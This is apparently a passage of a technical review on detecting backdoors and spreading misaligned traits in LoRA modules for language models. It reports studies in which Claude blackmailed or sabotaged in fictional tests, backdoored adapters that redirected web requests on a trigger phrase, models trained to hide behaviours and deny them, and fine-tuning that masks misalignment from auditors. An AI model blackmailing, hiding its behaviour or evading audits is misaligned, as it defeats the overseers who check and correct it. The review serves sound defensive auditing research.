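These tests mostly measure style. A model that stays sarcastic after a user asks for a neutral tone has a persistent style, but it is also ignoring a reasonable request. The tests don't measure whether a loving model would still act lovingly when that conflicts with its instructions.

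The traits that models chose for themselves give better evidence that values carry over. Maiya and colleagues offered a model two traits at a time from a list of about 150, told it to adopt one without saying which, and had a judge identify the choice from the answer. The constitutions described only desired traits, yet training also made the models avoid the opposites. After training on the loving constitution, the average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87.

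When asked about the unwanted husband, the Llama model with the misaligned persona gently encouraged the user to see the marriage as suffocating and not worth continuing, but never mentioned murder. A tester looking for blatantly evil answers could miss a module like this.

### Predicting how far a trait will spread

Mukherjee and colleagues trained five models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to flatter users who ask legal or medical questions. They then measured the same trait in other domains, such as cooking and home repair. If p is the rate in the trained domain and q the rate in an untrained one, they found that

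Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% about 2. The slope β measures how strongly the trait spreads as the model learns it better, and α sets the starting level.

For example, suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. If a model gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time, Φ⁻¹(p) = 0, so Φ⁻¹(q) = −0.5 and the predicted rate of unsafe home repair advice is 31%. If the medical rate is 84%, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1, so Φ⁻¹(q) is about −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1 and the predicted rate is 54%. If the medical rate is 98%, Φ⁻¹(q) is about 0.7 and the predicted rate is 76%.

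For each pair of domains, the five models fell close to a single line, which accounted for at least 90% of the variation in all 14 pairs shown in the main results. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so reducing the trait's spread to other domains also weakened it in the trained domain.

Predictions for a new model were less accurate. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line on four models and used it to predict the fifth, the typical error was about 10 percentage points. The slope for sports to medicine was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

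This study gives the most direct comparison between adapters and full fine-tuning. (It uses "full-model fine-tuning" to mean either one, as long as the training reaches every layer.) On Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes for LoRAs of ranks 1 to 256 and for full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13. A low rank therefore doesn't confine a bad trait to the cases used in training.

Where the module attaches matters more. Training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63 from medicine to home repair, compared with 0.37 for the last three. In pairs of runs that had learned the unsafe trait about equally well, to a rate of at least 50%, the late-layer run gave less unsafe advice in other domains 94% of the time, by a median of 28 points. Flattery spread almost completely whichever layers were trained. Mukherjee and colleagues don't know why depth matters for unsafe advice but not for flattery.

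### Reasons carried further than examples

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure in Anthropic's own models. Fictional tests gave Claude Sonnet 4 a goal and a chance to reach it unethically, by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model took that chance 22% of the time on average.

The obvious remedy was to train on test-like scenarios in which the assistant behaves well. About 10,000 of these cut the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the assistant's answers also discussed its ethics and values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on test-like scenarios did not help on separate automated audits, which looked for misbehaviour in other situations.

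In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on it produced about the same 1% rate with 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the test-like scenarios, and the model trained on it did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

The two datasets differed in how Claude wrote the answers as well as in who faced the dilemma, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of the two. It does show that a model can score near zero for misbehaviour on one test and still misbehave elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues also saw this in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had been trained on the test-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later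 models.

They describe the training as further fine-tuning of Claude models and don't mention adapters in their account of the method, so this is evidence more about training data than about add-on modules. In a side result that supports the persona explanation, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training were partly tied to the character called Claude.

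### What a small module can change

A small module can have such effects. Mukherjee and colleagues cite work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who caused broad misalignment with rank-one LoRA updates at a middle layer. If the persona explanation is right, that makes sense, because the module only has to make the host more likely to play a character it can already produce. The module doesn't have to contain a villain's opinions on marriage, medicine and computer security. As with the 13 parameters that improved arithmetic, most of what produces the behaviour would be in the host.

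This makes it hard to predict what a module will do from its training data. A LoRA whose description mentions only code may change medical advice, and testing it on code would not reveal this. The fitted lines help only someone who knows the training domain and has already measured other models on the same pair of domains. People who get a module from a stranger usually have neither the training domain nor those measurements.

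Later repairs can also seem to work when they haven't. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour in a misaligned model. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Jan Dubiński and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning hid the misalignment from general tests and left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training data. Mixing the bad data with good data had the same result. A tester who doesn't know what those prompts looked like may never see the behaviour. This is a reason to examine the module's weights and its effects inside the host model as well as its answers.

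## What can be read from a module's weights without running it?

A backdoor is present in the weights whether or not anyone types its trigger, so reading them might reveal a backdoor that testing with prompts would miss. Reading files also takes much less compute than running thousands of modules from a public hub. But a weight file is hard to interpret because it is a long list of numbers with no labels. Some methods translate parts of it into words, and others compare it with modules whose contents are known.

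### Splitting a change into directions

Most of these methods start with singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part has an input direction v and an output direction u, both of length 1, and a singular value σ that gives the part's strength. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

For example, take a LoRA whose weight difference ΔW has rows (6, 8) and (4, −3). Its decomposition is

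ΔW = 10u₁v₁ᵀ + 5u₂v₂ᵀ,

where u₁ = (1, 0), v₁ = (0.6, 0.8), u₂ = (0, 1) and v₂ = (0.8, −0.6). For the input v₁, the first entry of the output is 6 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8 = 10 and the second is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. So the module turns one unit of v₁ into ten units of u₁, and likewise one unit of v₂ into five units of u₂. Keeping only the stronger part leaves a matrix with rows (6, 8) and (0, 0). The squares of its entries add up to 100, out of 125 for the full matrix, so it holds 80% of the change by that measure.

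The decomposition depends only on the product BA, so nobody can disguise a module by choosing different factors with the same product. The signs of u₁ and v₁ are still arbitrary, because flipping both leaves their product unchanged.

### From a direction to a list of words

The host's last matrix, E, turns the residual stream into token scores and has one row for each token. The host's attention output matrix and last feed-forward matrix write directly to the residual stream. If a module changes one of these two, we can also multiply an output direction of the change by E to list the tokens that direction affects most.

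Because u₁ and −u₁ are equally valid choices, a list of tokens ranked by their scores along u₁ shows which words the change affects, but not whether it makes them more or less likely. Suppose the rows of E for three tokens are (0.9, 0.1) for "hacked", (0.1, 0.2) for "the" and (−0.8, 0.3) for "safe". Using u₁ = (1, 0) gives them scores of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.8, which would suggest that the module promotes "hacked", while using −u₁ reverses the signs and would suggest that it promotes "safe".

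Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, tried this on Llama-3.2-3B, using backdoors that make the model write "HACKED". They took the strongest direction of the change to one attention output matrix and recorded where a form of "hack" appeared among its top 20 tokens, or 21 if none did. The average position was 4.75 when 5% of the training examples contained the backdoor, 9.59 at 3%, and 20.35 at 1%, so at 1% the word was hardly ever on the list. Clean LoRAs averaged 21.

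The list also doesn't show when the module uses the direction. The input direction v describes what the module responds to, but it is a pattern of activations inside the host, not a phrase that someone could type. Reading the input side may still help. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, cites a method by Snigdha Chandan Khilar that finds a token of the trigger phrase. The method examines the early-layer matrices that read each token and compares their changes with the changes in clean fine-tunes.

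Changes spread over many directions or layers are harder to read. In three full fine-tunes that Bulut examined, the 16 strongest directions of a feed-forward matrix typically accounted for only 15% to 19% of its change, measured by squared size as above. A rank-8 LoRA has at most eight directions per matrix, so a reader can list them all, but there may be hundreds across the host. A direction that enters the stream at an early layer also passes through all the later layers, which may change it substantially before it reaches E.

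### Classifiers trained on known modules

Another approach is to train a classifier on many modules whose contents are known. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduced each LoRA to 20 numbers, five for each of the four attention matrices in layer 21. These are the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, the largest singular value's share of the total, how evenly the strengths are spread, and how many extreme entries the matrix has. In the worked example above, the share would be 10/(10 + 5), or about 0.67. The researchers expected a backdoor to raise this share, because a simple rule linking a trigger to a response needs few directions.

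For each of three hosts, a simple classifier fitted to 400 clean and 100 backdoored LoRAs made no mistakes on 50 new ones of each kind. The test was easy in some ways, though. The test LoRAs had the same two triggers as the training ones ("cf" and "Important update:"), and the classifier examined the layer where the LoRAs had been attached. Fifty clean modules are also too few to rule out a false alarm rate that would matter on a public hub. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean modules has about an 8% chance of flagging none of 50, and on a hub with 10,000 clean modules it would raise about 500 false alarms.

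The classifier needs a new set of labelled LoRAs for every host, because the most informative statistic differed between hosts. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who did could train the backdoor to spread over more directions, though this might make the backdoor less effective. Bulut points out that the clean models in this kind of research do ordinary tasks, and apparently none has a harmless hidden rule as narrow as a backdoor. A classifier might therefore be detecting any narrow rule, harmless or not.

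### How W2T reads a LoRA

W2T, the system built by Han and colleagues, aims to read much more than a yes or no. It works in four steps:

1. For each adapted matrix, it writes B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A. The columns of each Q have length 1 and are at right angles, and each R is a small r by r matrix. The product R_B R_Aᵀ has the same singular values as BA, so W2T decomposes this small matrix and uses the Q's to recover the full directions. This took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 73 for decomposing BA directly. A fixed rule then settles the signs.
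2. It turns each part (u, v and σ) into a vector, much as a language model turns a word into an embedding.
3. A small transformer compares the parts within one matrix and combines them into a single vector, giving more weight to the stronger parts.
4. A second transformer receives these vectors, labelled by layer and type of matrix, and produces one vector for the whole LoRA. A final layer makes the prediction.

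Han and colleagues first tested whether W2T could identify features of the training data. They report AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random LoRA with a feature above a random LoRA without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| What each LoRA learned from | LoRAs | Features to predict | W2T | Method of Putterman and colleagues | Best method using raw A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
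| 21 pictures of one celebrity | 10,177 | 40 | 89.6% | 89.5% | 60.7% |
| One picture of a bird | 11,788 | 312 | 73.7% | 69.8% | 50.4% |
| One short text | 20,000 | 28 emotions | 61.3% | 47.8% | 51.8% |

On faces and birds, the two methods that account for the ambiguity of the factors did far better than those that ignore it. When Han and colleagues removed the first step from W2T, its scores on faces fell almost to the level of the raw methods. The emotion result, the only one in the table that involves a language model, is weak, perhaps because each of those LoRAs was trained on a single text and there was little to find.

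W2T was better at predicting accuracy. Han and colleagues trained 10,000 LoRAs on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with different learning rates and training lengths. W2T predicted their test accuracy with an average error of 0.32 percentage points. But all these LoRAs were trained on the same task, and training settings affect the size of a LoRA's weight difference as well as its accuracy, so the result doesn't show that W2T could predict the accuracy of an unfamiliar module.

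The third test was finding modules related to a given one. Han and colleagues took the version of W2T trained on ARC-Easy and used it to search a pool of 1,296 LoRAs trained on four other tasks. A score of 100 means that the ten closest matches all came from the right task. Each task made up about a quarter of the pool, so a random order would score about 25. W2T scored 99 on harder science questions, 88 on short Python programs and 51 on yes-or-no questions. On grade-school mathematics it scored 25, no better than chance, while a plain comparison of the raw weights scored 33.

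W2T also reached an AUROC of 89.2% on face LoRAs for a slightly later version of the same image model. Han and colleagues did not test it on merged or combined modules.

### Large collections of image adapters

Collections of LoRAs for image models are larger, because each one is quick to train. In *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, Duszenko and Bielak (2025) released 100,000 rank-1 LoRAs for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Each was trained on 4 to 15 pictures from one of ten categories, such as dogs or airplanes. Classifiers given only the weights chose the right category 42% of the time with a collection of 1,000 LoRAs, 81% with 10,000 and 93% with 50,000.

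It's less clear what the classifiers detected. On the largest of these collections, five summary statistics (the mean, median, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of all the weights) did as well as the full list of 99,648 weights. On the smallest, a single value matrix in the layers that process the text prompt gave 97% accuracy, while many layers that handle only the image were near chance. Every training prompt named the category, in the form "a photo of sks dog". Training changes A only along directions that occur in its inputs, and that matrix takes the encoded prompt as input. So the classifier may have detected only the word "dog", and nothing about the pictures.

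Duszenko and Bielak also tried to detect harmful content, using 80 LoRAs trained on sexually explicit anime and 80 trained on neutral pictures. They reached 98% accuracy, but the test set had only 32 LoRAs, and they chose the best layer by its performance in the evaluation. The neutral pictures came from ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, so a classifier that could tell drawings from photographs would also have scored well.

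There is better evidence that the weights of image LoRAs hold visual content. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) used a sample from an existing collection of 64,974 LoRAs, each trained to reproduce one artificial face. For each of several features, they fitted the direction in weight space that best separated LoRAs with the feature from those without it. Moving a LoRA's weights along the baldness direction gradually removed the hair from the person it generated, without changing the expression or skin tone. Editing the weights directly worked about as well as editing a compressed version produced by a network they had trained. In the compressed version, the directions for sex and glasses produced clear changes, but the direction for an oval face had little effect.

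This is stronger evidence than a classifier's score because it shows that the direction affects the output. The scores on held-out LoRAs are less convincing because the collection contains only 9,256 distinct faces, and LoRAs for the same face could be in both the training and test sets.

### Readings that need no labelled examples

Someone who receives a single unfamiliar module usually has no labelled collection to compare it with. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) instead use the singular directions of the module itself. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, they take the 20 strongest output directions of the change to that matrix, or 40 per layer. They then run the model on ordinary conversations and record the range of alignment between its activations and each direction. If a later input falls outside the range for any direction, their monitor flags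 the input and widens the range.

The chance of a false alarm falls as the monitor sees more ordinary traffic. Each of n ordinary inputs is equally likely to score highest on a given direction, and likewise lowest, so the chance that the newest input sets a record high or low is 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model with 40 directions per layer has 1,280 directions, so after a million inputs the limit is 2 × 1,280/1,000,000, or about 0.26%.

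On four published LoRAs with different backdoors, the monitor flagged every answer to a prompt containing the trigger, with false alarms on under 1% of ordinary inputs. On a fifth, it flagged only 67% of such answers. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the fifth model's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". These words were common in the ordinary conversations, so the monitor had learned to treat them as normal. The monitor did much better with other trigger words.

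They also used the directions to audit three open models, OLMo, Qwen and Llama, by running a million conversations through each and having GPT-5.1 describe what the conversations at the extremes of each direction had in common. Emoji appeared in 26 descriptions for Qwen, 1 for OLMo and 2 for Llama. When they tested the models on prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. So the method identified Qwen as the heaviest emoji user but missed the large difference between OLMo and Llama.

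Choosing the directions requires only the weights, but the monitor and the audit both run the model. An audit can't find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger.

Singular values can also help auditors get a model to disclose a hidden behaviour. AuditBench is a set of 56 models made with LoRAs, covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The models were also trained not to admit to these behaviours. In most of the matrices in one of these LoRAs, a single singular value was much larger than the rest. The auditors guessed that the strongest part held the behaviour and the weaker parts held the training to conceal it. They cut each weight difference down to rank 1, as in the example with rows (6, 8) and (0, 0), and attached the reduced LoRA to the host. They then asked the model 15 general questions about odd habits, and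 GPT-5 made ten guesses from the answers. An attempt succeeded if one of the guesses was right.

The success rate was 85% to 98% for models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% for models that learned it from transcripts of conversations showing it. The lower range is close to what auditors achieved without this method.

The gap may arise because the transcript-trained models were less able to describe their own behaviour. Before the training against confession, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour 59% of the time and the transcript-trained ones 10.5%. Removing the concealment can't make a model confess if it never learned to describe its behaviour. The auditors also found that the changes in the transcript-trained models were less concentrated in one direction. They have not confirmed that the strongest part contains the behaviour.

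AuditBench also suits the method because each model has only one hidden behaviour. On another model, trained to exploit 52 biases in a grader, the rank-1 version revealed none, and the rank-2 and rank-3 versions revealed three each.

### A language model as the reader

Language models can read text and write analysis code, so perhaps they could also inspect weights. Early results on small networks are mixed:

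- In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude identified which Atari game a small network had learned to play in three of four cases. It found which bytes of the game's memory had large weights and then had to recall which game uses those bytes.
- *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026) reports no case in which a language model found something in trained weights that a simple statistic missed.
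- *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model specifically to read the weights of tiny transformers. According to Bulut, it detected 94% of the backdoored ones in its best setting but also flagged 20% of the clean ones.

Bulut made the language model's job easier by having a script first turn the weight difference into one page of text, which GPT-6 Astra then reads. GPT-6 Astra also gets six example tasks and a brief stating what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It gives a probability that the fine-tuned model does something relevant to security that the brief doesn't cover, and a probability above 50% counts as a flag.

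The models were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. The backdoor changes where the code sends its request. If the prompt contains a phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial", a request meant for billing.northwind.test goes to billing.northwind.invalid.

The page has two tables with 40 rows each. The first projects the strongest directions of the change in every layer onto the vocabulary, as described above, and lists the tokens that stand out most from those in clean fine-tunes. The second covers the whole change, but only in the feed-forward part of the last layer. The script takes 115 tokens from the answers to the example tasks and feeds the embedding of each into that layer before and after fine-tuning. This table keeps the sign of the change, so it lists the words that the change promotes. On a typical page for a backdoored fine-tune,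 one row shows that the model now favours "invalid" at the token "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes showed this shift.

The reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, or 2.2%. Its verdicts depended on both the evidence and the brief. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, it flagged none of the 47, but when he removed the same number of other rows, it flagged 41. When the brief allowed the redirect, it flagged only one.

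The method worked much less well on other backdoors. The reader flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to a new destination and 11 of 16 that redirected them to a look-alike domain, but only 6 of 15 that sent an additional request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. The reader also flagged 2 of 16 models with harmful rules proposed by another language model. Bulut had designed the page around the main redirect and had instructed the reader to check where requests were sent.

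The detection may depend mostly on what the page contains rather than on the language model reading it. A short script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, though it raised more false alarms (26 of 320). The language model did better than the script across the full set of comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Why the same page failed on LoRAs

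Bulut also tried a simple comparison that requires running the model. The original and fine-tuned models processed the six example tasks with their correct answers, and a script listed the next tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. None of the tasks contains the trigger, but the list can still reveal the backdoor because fine-tuning also made "invalid" somewhat more likely in ordinary tasks, even when the model went on to write the correct address. GPT-6 Astra then read the resulting page with the same instructions as before.

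| Models | Flagged from the weights | Flagged after running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRAs | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRAs | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The LoRAs had clearly learned the backdoor, but the page made from their weights didn't show it, probably because they changed only the attention matrices. The last feed-forward part was the same as in the host, so the second table, which showed the redirect most clearly in full fine-tunes, was empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48 backdoored LoRAs, and the reader flagged none of those.

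Bulut limits the conclusion to one page design and two LoRA configurations, and says it doesn't rule out reading adapters from their weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' classifier did detect backdoors in LoRAs on attention matrices, although it was trained on labelled examples. Thinking Machines recommends adapting the feed-forward matrices too, which would fill the second table, but Bulut didn't test a LoRA that does this.

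Bulut also doesn't claim that running the model is always better. On full fine-tunes, the difference between 40 and 46 could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The backdoors were strong, making up 4% to 22% of the training examples, and at 4% the reader of the weight page found only 11 of 16. A check on a 1-billion-parameter host detected all 9 backdoored models and raised no false alarms among 27 clean ones, but these are too few to say much about larger models. Bulut did not test an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker controls the weights from which the script writes the page, and so might be able to influence the language model that reads it.

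## What do probes and internal measurements show when a module runs?

Bulut could detect backdoored LoRAs only by running the models, and looked only at next-token probabilities. A running model also produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. A tester can record these with and without the module attached, but it is harder to work out which ones mean something and which ones the model uses.

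### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. Most probes are linear. They multiply each entry of the activation h by a weight, add up the results and add a constant:

s = w · h + b

If s is above zero, the probe predicts that the property is present.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish medical questions from others. For simplicity, each activation has two entries. Two medical questions give (3, 1) and (2, 4), and two other questions give (0, 3) and (1, 2). Training might produce w = (2, 0) and b = −3. The medical questions then score 3 and 1 and the others score −3 and −1, so the probe classifies all four correctly. A new question with the activation (4, 2) scores 5, so the probe classifies it as medical.

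The probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Suppose the probe reads the first entry, but only the second affects how likely the model is to recommend a doctor. Changing the first entry would then have no effect on the advice, even though the probe reads it accurately. Similarly, a model may represent that an option is dishonest without this affecting its choice.

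A probe can also learn the property by itself. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights and a constant, enough to fit almost any labelling of 3,585 examples perfectly. Testing it on new examples helps, but the probe may still have memorised which words go with which label.

A control task checks for this. The tester assigns each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels, which it can do only by memorising them. If the probe scores 97% on the real property and 95% on the random labels, the first score is poor evidence about the model. When testing a module, the tester should also train the probe on the host model without the module, because equal accuracy there would mean that the module didn't add the information.

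To find out whether the model uses the information, the tester has to change it, for example by removing it (ablation). Setting the first entry of (4, 2) to zero leaves the tendency to recommend a doctor at 3 × 2 = 6, while setting the second to zero lowers it to 0.

Swapping replaces part of an activation with the value from another run. If the host alone gives (4, 0) for this question, the module has added (0, 2). Putting the host's second entry into the adapted run lowers the tendency from 6 to 0, so the module's effect passes through that entry. Swapping is often safer than setting an entry to zero, because the network may never produce a zero there, and later layers may malfunction for that reason alone.

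### A module that produces one number per matrix

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, made a module that is unusually easy to measure. They attached a rank-1 LoRA to all seven weight matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained it for five passes over 1,000 reasoning traces (written-out solutions) from DeepSeek R1. The LoRA had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the host model.

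| Benchmark | Host | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The last column is less precise than it looks, because the LoRA fell short of full fine-tuning by only three of the 30 AIME problems, six of the 500 MATH problems and two of the 198 science questions. Still, the result agrees with the earlier evidence that rank 1 has enough capacity for this kind of training.

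At rank 1, A has a single row a and B has a single column b. At each matrix, the module therefore reduces the input x to one number, a · x, which sets how much of b it adds to the output. The module covers three feed-forward and four attention matrices in each of 64 layers, so it produces 7 × 64 = 448 of these numbers at each token.

These numbers would be less meaningful at higher ranks, where you can mix the rows of A without changing what the module does. At rank 1, only the scale and sign of each number are arbitrary.

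Each number is like a probe's score, with a as the weights. Unlike an ordinary probe's score, it is also part of the model's computation, because the module adds b in proportion to it. The addition could still have no effect on later layers.

To learn what each number responds to, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages on which it was most active. GPT-5 mini then described what the passages had in common and judged whether the description was clear and fitted all of them. In hand-picked examples, one number responded to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables in mathematics and another to the position numbers in the names of molecules.

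Only 22% of the LoRA's 448 numbers counted as cleanly interpretable, about the same share as for ordinary neurons in the host's feed-forward layers. The LoRA's numbers responded more often than those neurons to answers, mathematical symbols and phrases that people use when reasoning.

One number may respond to several unrelated things, so Ward and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on all 448 numbers together. The SAE represented them as a mixture of about 16 active features per token, out of 3,584. The researchers discarded the inactive features, which left about 2,000. Of these, 62% were cleanly interpretable and another 22% were broad but consistent.

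The rise from 22% to 62% shows that the SAE found patterns that are easier to name, but not that the module works through them. One language model both described and graded the features, and Ward and colleagues suspect that such descriptions often miss a feature's real role. They also didn't run the same process on random directions, which would show how many clean features an SAE finds in this text anyway.

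### Removing and swapping parts of a module

Ward and colleagues next set parts of the LoRA to zero and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 mattered most, as did the gate, one of the three feed-forward matrices. Without the LoRA's attention parts, the model scored worse on the benchmarks but still beat the host. Without its feed-forward parts, the model did badly on every benchmark and fell below the host on one. The attention parts had learned to work with the feed-forward parts, and removing those gave them inputs they had never received in training, so this result doesn't mean that the attention parts are harmful by themselves.

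The test of individual directions was inconclusive. If a direction represents second thoughts, strengthening it should make the model have more of them. Ward and colleagues saw no noticeable effect until they strengthened directions to more than 50 times their normal size, when the model kept backtracking and writing "Wait". But almost any disturbance that large might upset a model. The ablations show that some parts of the module matter a great deal, but nobody has confirmed what the individual directions do.

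Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, found that a module's effect can pass through parts of the host that the module doesn't change. They trained LoRAs only on the query, key and value matrices of a small Qwen model. When they disturbed the output of each block in turn, the feed-forward blocks accounted for 58.4% of the effect on the model's predictions and the attention blocks for 41.6%.

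That measurement is flawed because disturbing a feed-forward block changes the predictions even when no LoRA is attached. Zuo and colleagues therefore also recorded each block's output with the LoRA switched off, then inserted one of these outputs into the run with the LoRA on, changing nothing else. They report that this confirmed the role of the feed-forward blocks in two LoRA configurations.

The important layers also varied with the training data. Zuo and colleagues ranked the 24 layers by importance for LoRAs trained on Chinese instructions, English instructions, code and dialogue. Only the first three layers were in the top seven for all four. When two of these top-seven lists were compared, on average 39.5% of the layers that appeared in either list appeared in both. The figure for random lists would be about 17%, so the lists overlapped more than chance would predict but still differed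 considerably.

*Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of a LoRA produce its effect by removing one direction at a time. A single column of B normally has no fixed meaning, so the researchers first rewrote B so that its columns were at right angles, which left accuracy unchanged in all 14 conversions. A few late directions in the query, attention output and last feed-forward matrices produced most of the effect. The gate matrices, which mattered most in Ward's LoRA, were not among these, so a tester can't rely on one fixed place to look.

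### Traces on unrelated text

A tester who doesn't know what to probe for can subtract the host's activations from the adapted model's on the same text and examine the difference. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 33 models, each trained on one narrow subject. Twenty had learned false facts, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, from invented documents. Six gave bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

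They used 10,000 samples of web data unrelated to the training. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in the middle layer over all the samples. Averaging cancels out the part of the difference that varies with the text and leaves the part that stays constant. For example, the differences (1, 2), (−1, 2) and (0, 2) average to (0, 2).

They turned this average difference into words in two ways. The first inserts it into a prompt for repeating a token, so the model outputs the token closest to that vector. For the cat model, the top answers included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training subject, depending on the kind of model and the host.

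The second is steering, which adds the difference to the activations while the model answers an unrelated request. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

GPT-5 then used this material to guess what each model had been trained on, and another model graded the guesses from 1 to 5. A 2 usually meant the guess had the right general subject, and higher grades required specific details.

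| What GPT-5 could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The trace also affects how the models work. While a fine-tuned model processed text, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of its activation that lies along the average difference with the corresponding part of the host's activation. In the example with (4, 2) and (4, 0), that would change only the second entry. The replacement made all three models they tested worse at predicting their own training documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, possibly because the trace had biased them toward their training topic, such as cakes, whatever the text was about. Making the same replacement along directions taken from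 unrelated pairs of activations had almost no effect.

The test doesn't require the exact host. For ten of the false-fact models, GPT-5 did about as well when the comparison used an earlier version of the host, from before its chat training. This would help with a merged model if nobody has recorded its exact host.

The main objection, which Minder and colleagues raise themselves, is that such clear traces may appear only after narrow training. If every document is about cakes, a constant bias toward cakes can lower the model's training error. The researchers tested this by adding ordinary web text to 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the trace considerably, and when the amounts were equal, GPT-5's average grade never exceeded 2. In one small Llama model, adding 4,000 removed the trace entirely, though that model also learned the false facts less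 well. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

That limits the method where it would be most useful. Someone who hides a few hundred backdoor examples among many thousands of ordinary ones is mixing the data in this way, so the average difference on unrelated text would mostly reflect the ordinary training, if it showed anything.

### Dictionaries for the difference

An average over inputs can show only what the module does all the time. To find changes that appear on only some inputs, researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which give each input its own short list of active features.

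The simplest choice is an SAE already trained on the host. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, applied one to a small Gemma model before and after full fine-tuning on each of four tasks. The activations seemed to have hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 (1 means they point the same way). The lists of SAE features changed much more, with similarity as low as 0.557 in a late layer after training on logical inference.

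Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ noticeably. The angle between them is about 16°, and if they are equally long, their difference is 28% as long as either one.

The host's SAE also has no features for anything that training added. A crosscoder, a variant of the SAE, avoids this by learning one set of features for both models. Each feature j has one activation f_j but two directions, d_j for the host and d′_j for the fine-tuned model:

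h_host ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

h_tuned ≈ f₁d′₁ + f₂d′₂ + …

If d_j is close to zero and d′_j is long, the feature appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared a Gemma model before and after chat training. The original kind of crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed new, but many were also present in the host. Its training penalises long directions, so it can shrink d_j to zero for a concept that is merely weaker in the host. The crosscoder can also represent the host's version of the concept with a combination of other features. A crosscoder that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features active greatly reduced both problems.

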